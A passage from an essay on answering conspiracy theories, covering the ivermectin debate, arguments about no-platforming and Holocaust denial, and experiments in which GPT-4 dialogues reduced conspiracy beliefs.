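A commenter on Astral Codex Ten briefly gave the missing explanation for a rock formation off Japan. The rock was laid down in flat layers, and stress from the nearby plate boundary cracked it along vertical planes, so it breaks into blocks and steps. This explanation is an undercutting defeater, because it means the straight edges are no longer evidence that masons shaped the rock.

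Alexander says that nobody owed him help, but he complains that sceptics took up scarce space, such as the top search result for whether Atlantis was real, and filled it with insults. He thinks they either didn't understand the arguments, and so were frauds, or understood them and chose to mock him instead of helping. This leaves out sceptics who have never heard of the rocks but know from the general state of archaeology, as an amateur can, that there was no Atlantis. They aren't frauds, but they are the wrong people to write the article that everyone will find.

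Alexander told the story in February 2023, in reply to Chris Kavanagh, a psychologist who co-hosts the podcast *Decoding the Gurus*. Kavanagh had criticised him on Twitter for his long review of ivermectin. According to a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Kavanagh wrote that if studies had supported the drug, "it would have been adopted by medical and public health authorities". Alexander took him to mean that weighing the evidence was a mistake, and compared this to fideism, the view that religious belief should rest on faith rather than reason. He also called general replies, such as "the studies were probably small and badly done", an IOU for an explanation.

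Kavanagh's line is a better argument than Alexander allowed. In June 2020 a large British trial found that dexamethasone, an old and cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among Covid patients on ventilators. Britain approved it for Covid the same day, and other countries soon followed. Health authorities were willing to adopt a cheap drug that worked, so their rejection of ivermectin was evidence against it. Pointing this out is a rebuttal, but it doesn't explain the favourable ivermectin studies, and a believer who has read them will want an explanation.

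Kavanagh raised a broader worry when discussing popular science broadcasters in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *The seductiveness of secular gurus* (2026). He said laypeople struggle to tell someone who summarises evidence accurately from someone "good at giving the impression of doing that". Many of these speakers mix sound findings with speculation, and listeners who check the sound part come to trust the rest. He does not object to people consuming anything critically, but he thinks most are "consuming it for entertainment".

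This is a claim about how well most people can use evidence, not a form of fideism. The experiments in which a chatbot argued for conspiracy theories support it, since participants rated the side with more invented facts as stronger. Some of Alexander's commenters concluded that ordinary people are better off learning the signs of a crank than reading a long review. Others replied that a crank's admirers stop listening once you list the signs.

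After Kavanagh left a friendly comment, Alexander apologised for his tone. In a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, he granted that false theories can catch intelligent people, and advised the young to "trust experts over your own judgment" as a first approximation. He still had two objections to dismissal. First, people told that only idiots believe conspiracy theories will conclude that any theory they find convincing can't be one, because they aren't idiots. Second, people taught only to trust experts depend on whoever reports what the experts think. For example, the *New York Times* once reported that only 36% of economists supported school vouchers, which sounds as if most opposed them. In the survey, 19% were opposed, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

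Alexander defends long reviews partly as practice. When experts agree as firmly as they did about ivermectin, readers can work through the studies, see whether they reach the same answer, and look for their mistake if they don't. Mill would have approved, though the exercise suits someone with Alexander's training better than the average podcast listener.

Kavanagh then wrote a full response. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 264* (2023), Alexander called it fine and said he was "no longer sure we disagree about anything". He also promised to wait a week before answering any more insults on Twitter.

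They may still have differed about who reads such reviews. Alexander had in mind people on the fence, and thought you can never know that a particular believer is beyond persuading. Kavanagh's supporters had in mind a larger audience that had never doubted the experts, and worried that a long answer would make the theory look respectable.

### Ivermectin

In April 2020, Australian researchers reported that ivermectin stopped the Covid virus from multiplying in laboratory cells, though at concentrations far higher than a normal dose produces in the body. Doctors in many countries tried it, and most of the early studies were favourable. One Egyptian team reported about 90% fewer deaths. In July 2021, Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool and colleagues pooled eleven trials and reported a 56% reduction. Several countries, mostly in Latin America, adopted the drug. According to Alexander,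 most doctors and epidemiologists suspected for a while that it worked.

That month a London medical student, Jack Lawrence, examined the Egyptian team's data. Some patients appeared to have died before the study began, and blocks of records looked like copies of one another. The website that hosted the paper withdrew it. When Hill's team left out the trials they had reason to doubt, the benefit disappeared.

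In November 2021 Alexander reviewed 29 studies from a list kept by ivermectin's supporters, as he describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Response To Alexandros Contra Me On Ivermectin*. He set aside 13 as untrustworthy and another five that Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, an epidemiologist, distrusted. One Egyptian trial chose each patient's treatment by the day of the week, and its two groups were too different to compare. A Nigerian team's table implied that exactly half of 21 patients had headaches, but this turned out to be a harmless result of missing data. An Argentine study reported that nobody who took ivermectin caught Covid, against 58% of those who didn't. A co-author who asked for the data received only summaries and took his name off the paper. Alexander thinks fraud is the best explanation of that study, while his critic Alexandros Marinos, an entrepreneur, blames poor record-keeping.

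Eleven studies were left, and overall they still favoured ivermectin. So although many of the studies were bad, that didn't explain the pattern.

Avi Bitterman, a doctor, suggested that parasitic worms might explain why ivermectin appeared to protect against Covid in some trials. Ivermectin is normally used to kill such worms, including *Strongyloides*, which infects a large share of people in parts of the tropics. Doctors treat severe Covid with steroids, which weaken the defences that keep the worm in check, so an infected patient can die of worms. Ivermectin would prevent some of those deaths, and in a trial that would look like protection from Covid. In 2022, Bitterman and colleagues tested the idea by grouping trials by how common the worm was nearby. Where it was common, patients on ivermectin had about a quarter of the control group's risk of death. Where it was rare, their risk was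 only 16% lower, a difference small enough to be chance.

The hypothesis fits well but isn't proven. Few people died in these trials, and the places with many worms may have differed in other ways, including the quality of the research. The hypothesis also explains only the deaths. Alexander attributes the other good results, such as faster recovery, mostly to publication bias, meaning that favourable studies are more likely to be published. Marinos disputes that the evidence shows this.

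Large trials mostly settled whether ivermectin works against Covid. In Brazil in 2022, 14.7% of 679 outpatients on ivermectin needed hospital care or a long emergency stay, compared with 16.3% of 679 on a placebo. An American trial of almost 1,600 patients that year found a median recovery time of 12 days with the drug and 13 without. Both differences could have been due to chance. In a later British trial, where patients knew which treatment they were getting, those on ivermectin felt better about two days sooner but were no less likely to go to hospital.

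Ivermectin's supporters had a fair point about how people described such results. An Econlib article criticized researchers for writing "no benefit" when they were 91% or 93% confident of one, short of the conventional 95%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Ivermectin*, supporters made the same complaint about Alexander. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a drug does nothing. The Brazilian result is compatible with anything from 30% fewer bad outcomes to 16% more, but it rules out the spectacular benefit that had excited people.

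Mill's argument from partial truth applies here. If Bitterman is right, the favourable trials detected a real effect, and a doctor in a region where worm infections are common has good reason to consider ivermectin before giving a Covid patient steroids. Someone who dismissed every favourable study as fraud would have missed that.

Kavanagh's worry applies too, because Alexander made serious mistakes. He wrote that an Israeli team seemed to have buried a negative main result, when the result was positive and the team had reported it in the abstract. Most of his readers could not have known this was wrong. Marinos found the error while writing a 21-part reply, and Alexander, who admits he read only about half of it, apologised to the team. Alexander's reasons could be corrected because he had published them. Marinos has also offered $25,000 to anyone who can get the Brazilian trial's data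 released, and Alexander agrees that researchers should release their data or explain why they won't.

How sure anyone should have been about ivermectin depended on the date. One commenter on *On Investigating Conspiracy Theories*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that when nearly all the relevant experts have studied a claim at length and denounced it, they are almost never wrong. Another replied that experts hadn't rejected ivermectin in this way at first, when published reviews favoured it. Both seem right. A doctor who called ivermectin's supporters cranks in early 2021 was mocking a reasonable hypothesis, though it had failed by the end of 2022.

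"There is no evidence that it works" was a poor answer at either date. Scientists often use the phrase to mean that there is no good evidence, but a reader who has just seen thirty favourable studies will take it literally and know that it is false. Suppose she begins 90% sure that health officials are careful with facts, and thinks that careful officials would say this about such a drug 5% of the time and careless ones 50%. Her confidence drops to about 47%, and she will bring that lower confidence to what the officials say about vaccines.

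A truthful answer needn't be much longer. About thirty studies favoured the drug, but at least one appears to have been faked and many were badly run. Some patients in the tropics may have survived because the drug killed their parasitic worms. In large trials that compared patients who got the drug with similar patients who didn't, it made little or no difference.

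## Objections to answering in public

Some people who are sure a theory is false, and could explain why, still think it is a mistake to answer it in public. A professor who shares a stage with someone who denies the Moon landings may win every exchange and still leave the audience thinking the landings are a matter for debate.

### What an invitation tells an audience

No-platforming means refusing somebody a place to speak because of his views. Robert Simpson and Amia Srinivasan (2018), in *No Platforming*, trace the term to the 1970s, when Britain's National Union of Students barred student unions from giving a platform to the National Front, a fascist party. (This is not the Simpson who wrote on the dogmatism paradox.)

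Defenders of no-platforming usually argue that some speech harms people, but Neil Levy appeals to evidence instead. In *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (2019), he argues that an invitation to speak at a university is higher-order evidence in the speaker's favour, because the university chose her from many possible speakers and so presumably found her competent and sincere. Speaking from a soapbox in Hyde Park provides no such evidence, because the speaker chose herself.

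Suppose a student thinks there is a 5% chance that a critic of the Moon landings has a serious case, and that her university is 20 times as likely to invite a critic with a serious case as one without. When she sees a poster for such a critic's lecture, she should raise her estimate to about 51%, even though the university should never have put up the poster.

Levy thinks arguments can't undo this. The university can invite a second speaker for balance, or somebody in the audience can refute the lecture, but those replies are about the Moon. Only a fact about the invitation can undo it, for instance that the lecturer gave the university a large donation or is the dean's cousin. Once the student learns that, she can go back to 5%. Remarks about the person, which logic textbooks warn against, are therefore often the right reply to this kind of evidence.

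Levy is too quick to rule out argument, though. If an engineer in the audience explains the flagpole and the lecturer has no answer, that is evidence about the lecturer as well as about the flag. If critics with a serious case got stuck like this 10% of the time, and critics without one 80% of the time, a student who watched should go from 51% to about 12% confident that the lecturer has a serious case. But a student who saw only the poster stays at 51%, and so does anyone who later reads in the lecturer's biography that he has spoken there. News of the invitation reaches more people than the rebuttal does, which seems a better reason for Levy's conclusion than the one he gives.

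Levy says that creationists have sought debates with well-known scientists so they could say they had debated them. A scientist who accepted one such challenge describes it in the Reports of the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution. The debate was held in a Unitarian church, but three-quarters of the audience came from nearby fundamentalist churches. The creationist went on to sell a heavily edited recording, which still shows buyers that a scientist agreed to appear.

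People also draw conclusions from a refusal. A reader pointed out to Levy that speakers who lose a platform present themselves as dissident truth-tellers. Levy (2019) grants that this risk is real. He says that whether giving or refusing a platform confers more legitimacy is partly an empirical question, and that the answer may differ by issue. He therefore calls his argument in *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming* a powerful but not decisive consideration.

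Peters and Nottelmann (2021) argue in *Weighing the costs* that a university that turns critics away gives the public a reason to doubt that its conclusions have faced criticism, and to suspect that politics decides who may speak. They conclude that nobody has yet shown whether the reasons for or against turning speakers away are stronger. But they set aside speakers who manipulate their audiences or talk impressive nonsense, including typical flat-earthers and Holocaust deniers, because hardly anyone objects to turning them away. Their conclusion therefore applies much more to disputed moral and political views than to the claim that the Moon landings were faked.

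### Who judges competence

Anyone may speak in a park, but academics decide whom to hire and which essays to fail based on the content of what people say. Simpson and Srinivasan argue that academic freedom protects this power, so a university that turns away speakers who fall below a discipline's standards is exercising academic freedom, not violating it. They think that some once-open questions are now settled, and that people who reject the answers have put themselves outside the discipline. Their example is whether homosexuality is morally permissible, which they regard as settled within gender studies. By the same reasoning, a geology department needn't host somebody who says that the Apollo rocks are fakes.

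Alan Sokal, a physicist who in 1996 got a cultural studies journal to publish a nonsensical article as a hoax, is sceptical of appeals to disciplinary competence. In *Academic Freedom, No-Platforming, and Appeals to "Disciplinary Competence"*, Sokal (2026) asks what makes a question settled, what to do when two disciplines disagree about who is competent, and which fields count as disciplines. He argues that the answers should depend first on the quality of the evidence and only second on the sociology of the field.

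Wegener's case counts against a strict rule of refusing to debate rejected ideas. Under such a rule, American geologists in the 1920s could have refused to hear arguments for continental drift. Instead, American petroleum geologists held a symposium on it in 1926. Most of the contributors opposed the theory, but the geologists published the papers, so anyone could compare the arguments. Sokal's questions are easy to answer for the Moon landings, because geologists, engineers, astronomers and historians all agree and can say what evidence they rely on.

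*Not up for debate* (2026) argues that there can be reasons to let a dissenter speak even when a question is settled. One is Mill's point that people learn an opposing case best from someone who believes it. Peters and Nottelmann support this with an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, in which 47 people discussed in groups, by computer, how much compensation to award after an accident. One member of each group was secretly working for the researchers and argued from a script for a much larger sum than the others wanted. Participants who thought she meant it later listed more thoughts on both sides than those who knew she was playing devil's advocate.

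The experiment is small, and its question about compensation had no correct answer, so thinking of more points on both sides was clearly good. That is less obvious when one side is false. The "sincere" dissenter was also reading from a script, so the benefit came from the others believing she was sincere. Students might get much of the same benefit from a book or film by someone who really believes in the Moon hoax, without anyone having to invite a believer to speak.

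### The courtesy owed to a guest

Fantl also thinks it is wrong to invite a speaker to a campus if you know that what he says is both false and demeaning. Hosts owe their guests courtesy, so if a university invites a Holocaust denier, Jewish students will see their own university being polite to a man who calls their grandparents liars. *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* quotes Fantl as saying that the harm goes beyond offence to "a feeling of betrayal and isolation".

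Organisers often say that an invitation implies nothing about their own opinion of the speaker. Fantl replies that they can't defend the invitation if they admit to knowing that the speaker's words are false and demeaning. This will persuade only those who already accept his rule that such knowledge makes an invitation wrong, which Peters and Nottelmann don't. They think a university could announce that it had invited the speaker so that students could practise refuting him, and that those students would then have no good reason to feel betrayed.

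Such an announcement would also weaken the evidence that worries Levy, because nobody would take the invitation as a sign of competence. But few speakers would accept it, and the students the lecture demeans may not have asked for the practice. The Moon hoax theory, though, insults only the astronauts and the people who worked with them, so Fantl's argument hardly applies to it.

### Giving the next theory a better chance

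A written refutation can also lend standing to the view it rejects. In a comment reprinted on Astral Codex Ten, a reader told Scott Alexander that by taking conspiracy theorists' arguments seriously, he implied a higher prior for conspiracy theories than if he had dismissed them. His readers might adopt that prior and apply it to the next theory they came across. The commenter considered this harmful only if readers' priors weren't already too low.

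The effect could be large. Someone who thinks that one conspiracy theory in 1,000 is true will be about 1% confident in a theory after seeing an argument for it with a likelihood ratio of 10. If long reviews have led her to think that one in 200 is true, the same argument will make her about 5% confident.

But a careful review shouldn't have this effect on a careful reader. Someone who was impressed by the favourable ivermectin studies, and then learned from Alexander's review what was wrong with many of them, has reason to be warier of the next theory backed by impressive studies. We would need experiments to find out whether real readers remember the verdict or only that a clever man wrote 25,000 words on the subject.

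Alexander replied that some therapists used to avoid asking patients whether they were suicidal, for fear of planting the idea, but most later studies have contradicted that fear. Depressed people already know that suicide is an option, and people already knew about ivermectin. Prestigious journals had published large studies in its favour, several countries' medical guidelines recommended it, experts had told Congress that it worked, and senators had said so on national television. He thought an unfavourable blog post could hardly make it look more respectable. He added that he had seen the drug's supporters get angry at his article and make use of his mistakes, but had never seen them boast that he thought them worth answering.

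This is a good reply for a theory that is already famous, but it wouldn't justify writing 25,000 words about one with forty followers. Before the Fox documentary, NASA could reasonably have thought the Moon hoax theory was closer to the obscure kind.

Alexander also mentioned Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, from a 2009 quarrel, to let creationists have their debates, but against college students. Scientific American's *How to Handle Doubts about Evolution, Global Warming, Multiverses* recalls that the website Bloggingheads.tv had hosted conversations with Paul Nelson, who believes that the Earth is young, and Michael Behe, who argues that living things show signs of design. The biology writer Carl Zimmer and the physicist Sean Carroll, who both appeared on the site, objected. In Discover's *The Grid of Disputation*, Carroll described a long-running disagreement among scientists over whether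 to crush creationists in public debate or refuse to meet them "on neutral ground".

Levy's argument helps explain the appeal of this, since the credibility a debate confers depends on the standing of whoever agrees to take part. A creationist can advertise a debate with a famous biologist on a poster, but he gains little from debating a second-year student. Alexander thought his own low standing helped in the same way. He pointed out that he is not Anthony Fauci and is known for blogging about whether a terrible piece of Harry Potter fan fiction is secretly an allegory of alchemy.

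The student may lose. Levy notes that a creationist can beat even an evolutionary biologist, because winning a debate depends on presentation as much as on substance. A creationist who considers himself a scientist's equal may also refuse to debate the student, but then he can't truthfully say that nobody would debate him.

### Refusing a stage and refusing an answer

People who worry about lending standing to a theory can refuse to debate it and still answer it in other ways, though they often write as if a debate were the only way. When a visiting creationist challenged the biologist Jonathan Eisen's colleagues at the University of California, Davis, to a debate, and bet $250,000 that nobody could show him any evidence for large-scale evolution, Eisen declined. According to Denim and Tweed's *Science versus creationism* (2009), he was happy to discuss creationism, hold a panel on science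 and religion, and meet creationists to talk about their ideas. He refused only a "debate", because it would imply that creationism and evolution had equal standing.

Historians have had to think hardest about this distinction because of Holocaust denial. In the late 1970s Robert Faurisson, who taught literature in Lyon, began to claim in French newspapers that the Nazi gas chambers had never existed. Pierre Vidal-Naquet, a French historian of ancient Greece whose parents died at Auschwitz, replied in 1980 with the essay "A Paper Eichmann" and wrote four more over the next seven years. *Assassins of memory* (Vidal-Naquet, 1992) collects the essays in English. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books called the French edition "a merciless analysis" of the deniers' claims.

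Vidal-Naquet thought that historians should discuss Holocaust deniers but never debate them. People in a debate need to agree on what would count as evidence, and he thought the deniers had made sure that nothing could count against them. They treated survivors as liars or fantasists, documents as forgeries and confessions as the result of torture. He compared debating them to an astronomer debating someone who thinks the Moon is made of Roquefort cheese. He also opposed the 1990 French law that made Holocaust denial a crime, so he was not trying to stop them from publishing.

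The American historian Deborah Lipstadt takes the same position. She refuses to appear with Holocaust deniers because she thinks it would suggest there are two sides to the question, but she examined their claims at length in her book *Denying the Holocaust* (1993). In it she called David Irving, a British writer on the Second World War, one of the most dangerous deniers. Irving sued her and her publisher, Penguin, in London. English libel law required the defendants to prove that her statements were substantially true, so the defence had to answer Irving in detail.

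That job went mainly to Richard Evans, a historian at Cambridge. He and two research assistants spent well over a year tracing Irving's claims back to the documents he cited, and Evans wrote a report of more than 700 pages. One document was a note of a telephone call that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, made on 30 November 1941. It mentioned a trainload of Jews from Berlin, with the instruction that there was to be no liquidation. Irving presented it as proof that Hitler had forbidden the killing of Jews in general. But the note concerned only that train, nothing showed that the order came from Hitler, and the SS had already shot the passengers outside Riga that morning. In a note from the next day, Himmler wrote that SS administrators "have" to stay. Irving misread the German word for "have" as "Jews" and reported an order that Jews were to stay where they were.

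Anyone can misread handwriting, so one such mistake is weak evidence of bad faith. But Evans found that Irving's mistakes consistently favoured Hitler. If honest mistakes are equally likely to favour either side, ten will all favour the same side only about once in 500 times. In April 2000 the judge, Charles Gray, found that Irving was a Holocaust denier, an antisemite and a racist who had deliberately misrepresented the evidence.

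Evans did face Irving in person, since Irving acted as his own lawyer and cross-examined him for days. But the trial was very different from a television debate, because Irving had to hand over his private papers, both sides had months to study the documents, and the judge published long written reasons. The trial gave Irving a lot of publicity, but probably little credibility of the kind Levy describes. Anyone can bring a lawsuit, so he was more like the man on the soapbox than a guest speaker. The defence didn't call any Holocaust survivors, whom Irving could have questioned, and Lipstadt didn't testify.

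The defendants knew that the Holocaust had happened before Evans began his research, but that knowledge was not enough to answer Irving. Quassim Cassam's claim that we have a duty to answer even "crackpot" challenges, which McCormick disputes, is most plausible in cases like this. Deniers often cite the fact that nobody has ever found a written order from Hitler to kill the Jews. Someone who has no reply can still know that the Holocaust happened, but can't help a teenager who has just heard the argument and is starting to wonder.

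A good answer to Holocaust denial is short. In a recorded speech to SS generals in October 1943, Himmler spoke openly of exterminating the Jewish people, and the recording survives. The squads that shot Jews in the occupied Soviet Union reported their totals to Berlin. McCormick's objection that people have limited time is weaker here, because historians have already done the slow research. A history teacher should probably know this answer, while most other people only need to know where to find it.

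### Hiding a closed mind or showing it

It was clear from Evans's report that he had made up his mind. In a private conversation it is often less clear whether someone is open to persuasion, and Fantl thinks this creates a dilemma for closed-minded engagement. If you let the other person think you might change your mind, you deceive him. If you tell him you won't, you are likely to put him off and fail to persuade him. Fantl therefore thinks that people who shouldn't engage with an open mind often shouldn't engage at all.

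One of Fantl's examples is the Listening Project, an organisation that tries to change attitudes on subjects such as race by listening to people at length. Its founder, Herb Walters, talked to a man called Jeff, who had racist beliefs about the troubles of a nearby Black community. Walters asked friendly questions and seemed to accept the answers. Fantl thinks this was insincere, because Walters had to hide his disagreement and didn't fully explain why he was asking.

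Fantl also discusses McCormick's example of the friend who turned to QAnon. In Fantl's version, the friend calls you a sheep, says that Satan-worshipping paedophiles are taking over the government, and tells you to look at some websites. If you say that he believes this because he is out of work and lonely, he will swear at you. Fantl considers three gentler replies. You could tell him that you are worried about him and suggest a walk, say that he sounds like the man you both used to laugh at as students, or say that you always admired his ability to spot nonsense and ask what has happened to it.

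Fantl thinks all three are honest, or nearly so, but will often fail. The friend thinks CNN has duped you, and he wants you to go through the evidence with him point by point, not to counsel him. If you do that while nodding and calling parts of it promising, you are pretending. If you tell him you expect nothing to come of it, he has little reason to go on, especially if you can't say what is wrong with the evidence.

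McCormick replies that leaving something unsaid is not the same as deceiving. You can try to talk a friend out of using heroin without pretending that he might win you over to it. She also thinks a belief can be so tied to someone's identity that it behaves like an emotion. People who know a spider is harmless may still be afraid of it, and reciting the facts does little to help them. She would therefore begin by listening, so that the friend feels secure enough to take in new information. This means considering what causes his beliefs as well as his reasons for them, which can seem disrespectful. McCormick answers that it isn't disrespectful to blame a friend's sharp remark on hunger if you know he snaps when he hasn't eaten.

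Fantl agrees that this works for emotions people want to be rid of. When he wakes up worrying at night, it helps him remember that it is two in the morning. But when his parents told him as a teenager that he thought something only because he was young, it didn't change his mind. He also distinguishes harmless silence from deception. If you ask the way to a restaurant and don't mention that you only want to see a sign you remember from childhood, nobody would mind. An estate agent who conceals that the sellers are avowed Nazis, knowing that buyers might walk away, is doing something worse. The agent hides a fact because it would give people a good reason to act differently, and Fantl thinks people who hide a closed mind do the same.

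McCormick borrows a test from the philosopher Rae Langton, who was explaining Kant. You treat someone merely as a means if you make it impossible for her to share your goal. Langton imagines baking a cake with a friend in order to seduce the friend's boyfriend. The friend agrees to bake the cake, but she can't agree to the seduction because she doesn't know about it. McCormick suggests that the QAnon believer could share your goal if you described it as regaining his autonomy. This seems too easy, because he thinks that he is already free and that you have been fooled. He would be agreeing to the word "autonomy" but not to what you mean by it.

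In his reply to McCormick, Fantl concedes that you probably can be honest enough and still change someone's mind, and that this may be easier with a close friend or with someone who has asked you whether they are going wrong. He still thinks it takes "a certain kind of empathetic charisma", which he says he lacks, and that even charisma may not be enough online, where nobody can hear your tone of voice. So he and McCormick now disagree mainly about how hard it is.

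McCormick says there is much evidence that admitting to a closed mind doesn't work, but the overview she cites is a magazine article about changing people's minds on vaccines, which is only indirectly relevant. Daryl Davis's experience suggests otherwise. The Klansmen he befriended can hardly have thought that a Black man might come to believe in white supremacy, yet some of them changed their minds. Davis may well have the charisma that Fantl has in mind, though.

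Most people whose minds are closed about a conclusion can still be honest, because they can be open about much else. You could tell a friend who thinks the Moon landings were faked that you aren't going to stop believing in them, but that you don't know why the flag swings for so long and would like to find out. He may decide that this isn't enough. If he agrees, you can work on that question together, though not on whether anyone went to the Moon.

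## Experiments on rebuttal

Fantl and McCormick disagree about how hard it is to change someone's mind honestly. Researchers have been testing corrections on people with false beliefs for about twenty years, and for part of that time many researchers thought that correcting a false belief could strengthen it.

### The backfire effect

In 2005 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave 130 American students a mock news report in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. Some also read a correction, which said that an official investigation had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read only the report agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the war, compared with 64% of those who also read the correction. Nyhan and Reifler published the results in 2010 in *When Corrections Fail*, and the supposed tendency of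 a correction to strengthen the belief it targets became known as the backfire effect.

That comparison included only 33 conservatives, so a few different answers could have changed the result. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment the next year with different wording, the correction no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole, although a new correction about tax cuts did. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for the effect in five much larger experiments, reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). More than 10,000 people read corrections on 52 subjects, many of them politically charged, and none of the corrections backfired.

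Nyhan later changed his mind, writing in a 2021 article that backfire effects are rare and can't explain why false political beliefs last so long. He thinks corrections usually make people's beliefs more accurate, but the improvement fades, or politicians and the media drown it out by repeating the false claim. If he is right, answering the friend at dinner probably won't make him more certain, but the answer may no longer matter to him a month later.

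### What corrections achieve on average

*The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023), a review of 25 studies with 7,179 participants, concluded that most attempts to reduce such beliefs didn't work. In *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, Stasielowicz (2026) pooled 273 results from 56 samples, with 27,996 people in all, and found that interventions reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.16 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If it were 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the average reduction would be about 3 points.

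The average effect is small partly because many experiments tested their arguments on whoever signed up, including people who had never believed the theory. Someone who starts at 10 out of 100 can't fall by more than 10 points. Stasielowicz found slightly larger effects in samples that began with moderate or high levels of belief.

Fact-checking specific claims and fitting the content to the belief in question could also bring the effect above 0.3. Stasielowicz says in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) that examining dates, quotations, numbers and internal contradictions tends to work better than teaching general rules of scepticism. Offering another explanation of the events also helps. So the facts about the flagpole would probably help the friend more than a lesson on how to spot a conspiracy theory. These findings don't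 fully show that topic rebuttals work better than technique rebuttals, since pointing out a contradiction in someone's theory is partly a matter of technique.

Stasielowicz also told Dolan that some interventions seemed to strengthen conspiracy thinking, and that a bad one can be worse than none. That may be true, but chance alone would produce some results of this kind. If an intervention really has the average effect of 0.16, and a researcher gives it to one of two groups of 100 people, that group will still come out more conspiratorial than the other about one time in eight.

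There are other reasons to be cautious about the average. Stasielowicz rated 82% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, largely because participants can guess what an intervention is for and may answer accordingly. Studies with a higher risk of bias didn't report larger effects, which is somewhat reassuring. Few of the studies overall checked whether the change lasted.

Corrections of false scientific claims have done about as well. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis in 2023 that pooled 205 results from 60,861 people and found an average effect of 0.19. They concluded that the corrections had not, on average, succeeded, because the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.06 to 0.43. Their average is almost the same as Stasielowicz's, and their conclusion differs because their estimate is less certain. Corrections did better when they were detailed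 and when the subject wasn't politically divisive, and worse when the subject was health.

### Conversations with people who believe

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier rebuttals had failed because they were too general. People often believe the same theory for different reasons, and a rebuttal that leaves out a believer's own reason gives him little cause to change his mind. Scott Alexander made the same complaint about the sceptics who never explained the underwater pyramids.

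A large language model can answer each person separately. In two experiments, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. The researchers kept only people who answered 50 or more. The model then argued against the theory over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, while a control group chatted with it about something else, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

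In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 21% among people who discussed it and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. In the second, it fell by 19% among people who discussed it and by 3% in the control group, a difference of 12.3 points. The researchers asked people again ten days and two months after the first experiment, and belief was about the same as just after the conversation. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up, but the effect would still be 12.7 points if all of them had gone back to their original beliefs.

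In standard deviations, the effects were 1.15 and 0.79, about seven and five times Stasielowicz's average. This comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage because everyone started in the upper half of the scale. Their ratings therefore varied less than a mixed group's would, so the same fall in points came to more standard deviations. Even so, a fall of 12 to 17 points is large for eight minutes with a chatbot.

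The effect also lasts longer than you would expect from Nyhan's account, possibly because many participants chose old subjects, such as the Kennedy assassination, which politicians rarely bring up. The conversations immediately reduced belief in newer and more political theories too. Belief that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election fell by about 11 points more than in the control group, but Costello and colleagues didn't report whether that change lasted.

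A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on mind control. Their belief in it didn't fall significantly, which is the result you would hope for, but there were too few of these participants to show much either way.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

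A chatbot gives reasons, but it is also polite, replies at length and seems to have no stake in the matter, and people may defer to a machine. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed these features one at a time to find out which of them matter.

Their first experiment had 1,290 participants, who began at an average of about 82 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned each to one of eight versions of the procedure, in which GPT-4 did the arguing.

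| What the researchers changed | Participants | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original conversation) | 333 | 10.9 |
| Told the model to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Told the model to be as brief as it could | 137 | 13.8 |
| Told participants that it was a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Told participants that the model would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
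| Left participants' own evidence out of the statement they rated | 164 | 13.3 |
| Had participants rate their belief before describing their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| Told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly did worse than the original. In it, the model still said the theory was false, but it offered analogies, acknowledged people's feelings and asked them to think of those affected, such as the victims of the 11 September attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. This was a courteous dismissal, because the model rejected the theory without giving reasons relevant to it. Of those who started above 50, about 6% ended below it, compared with 16.5% after the original conversation.

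The instruction removed several things at once, including facts, sources and logical argument, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the effect. But it does weaken the worry that participants moved the slider only to please the researchers. People who got the version without facts could see just as well what the model was trying to get them to do, yet they moved the slider by less than 4 points.

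The two versions that were open about the purpose are relevant to Fantl's worry that admitting to a closed mind puts people off. Participants who knew what the model was trying to do changed their views nearly as much as the rest, and calling the exchange a debate did not noticeably weaken the effect. This is better evidence than the magazine article McCormick cited, but it is not decisive. People don't expect to change a chatbot's mind, so a closed mind may bother them less in a chatbot than in a friend.

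The experiment also had a good chance of detecting a difference between two versions only if it was at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the original effect. Disclosing the aim might reduce the effect by two or three points, and this experiment wouldn't show it. For each version except the one without facts, Costello and colleagues calculated a probability of at least 97% that it kept at least half the effect. This is a weaker claim than that the changes made no difference.

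In the brief version, the model wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made a third fewer factual claims, and belief fell by at least as much. This is useful for people with little time to argue, since a persuasive answer may not need to be anywhere near 25,000 words.

The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the back-and-forth was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 1.4 after one about an unrelated subject. In a third group, each participant got a single message from the model answering their own theory and reasons, and belief fell by 11.8 points. The researchers estimated that the single message kept 79% of the full effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. An expert who writes one careful reply to a believer and declines to correspond further may therefore do most of the good that a longer exchange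 would have done.

### What moved people, and how far

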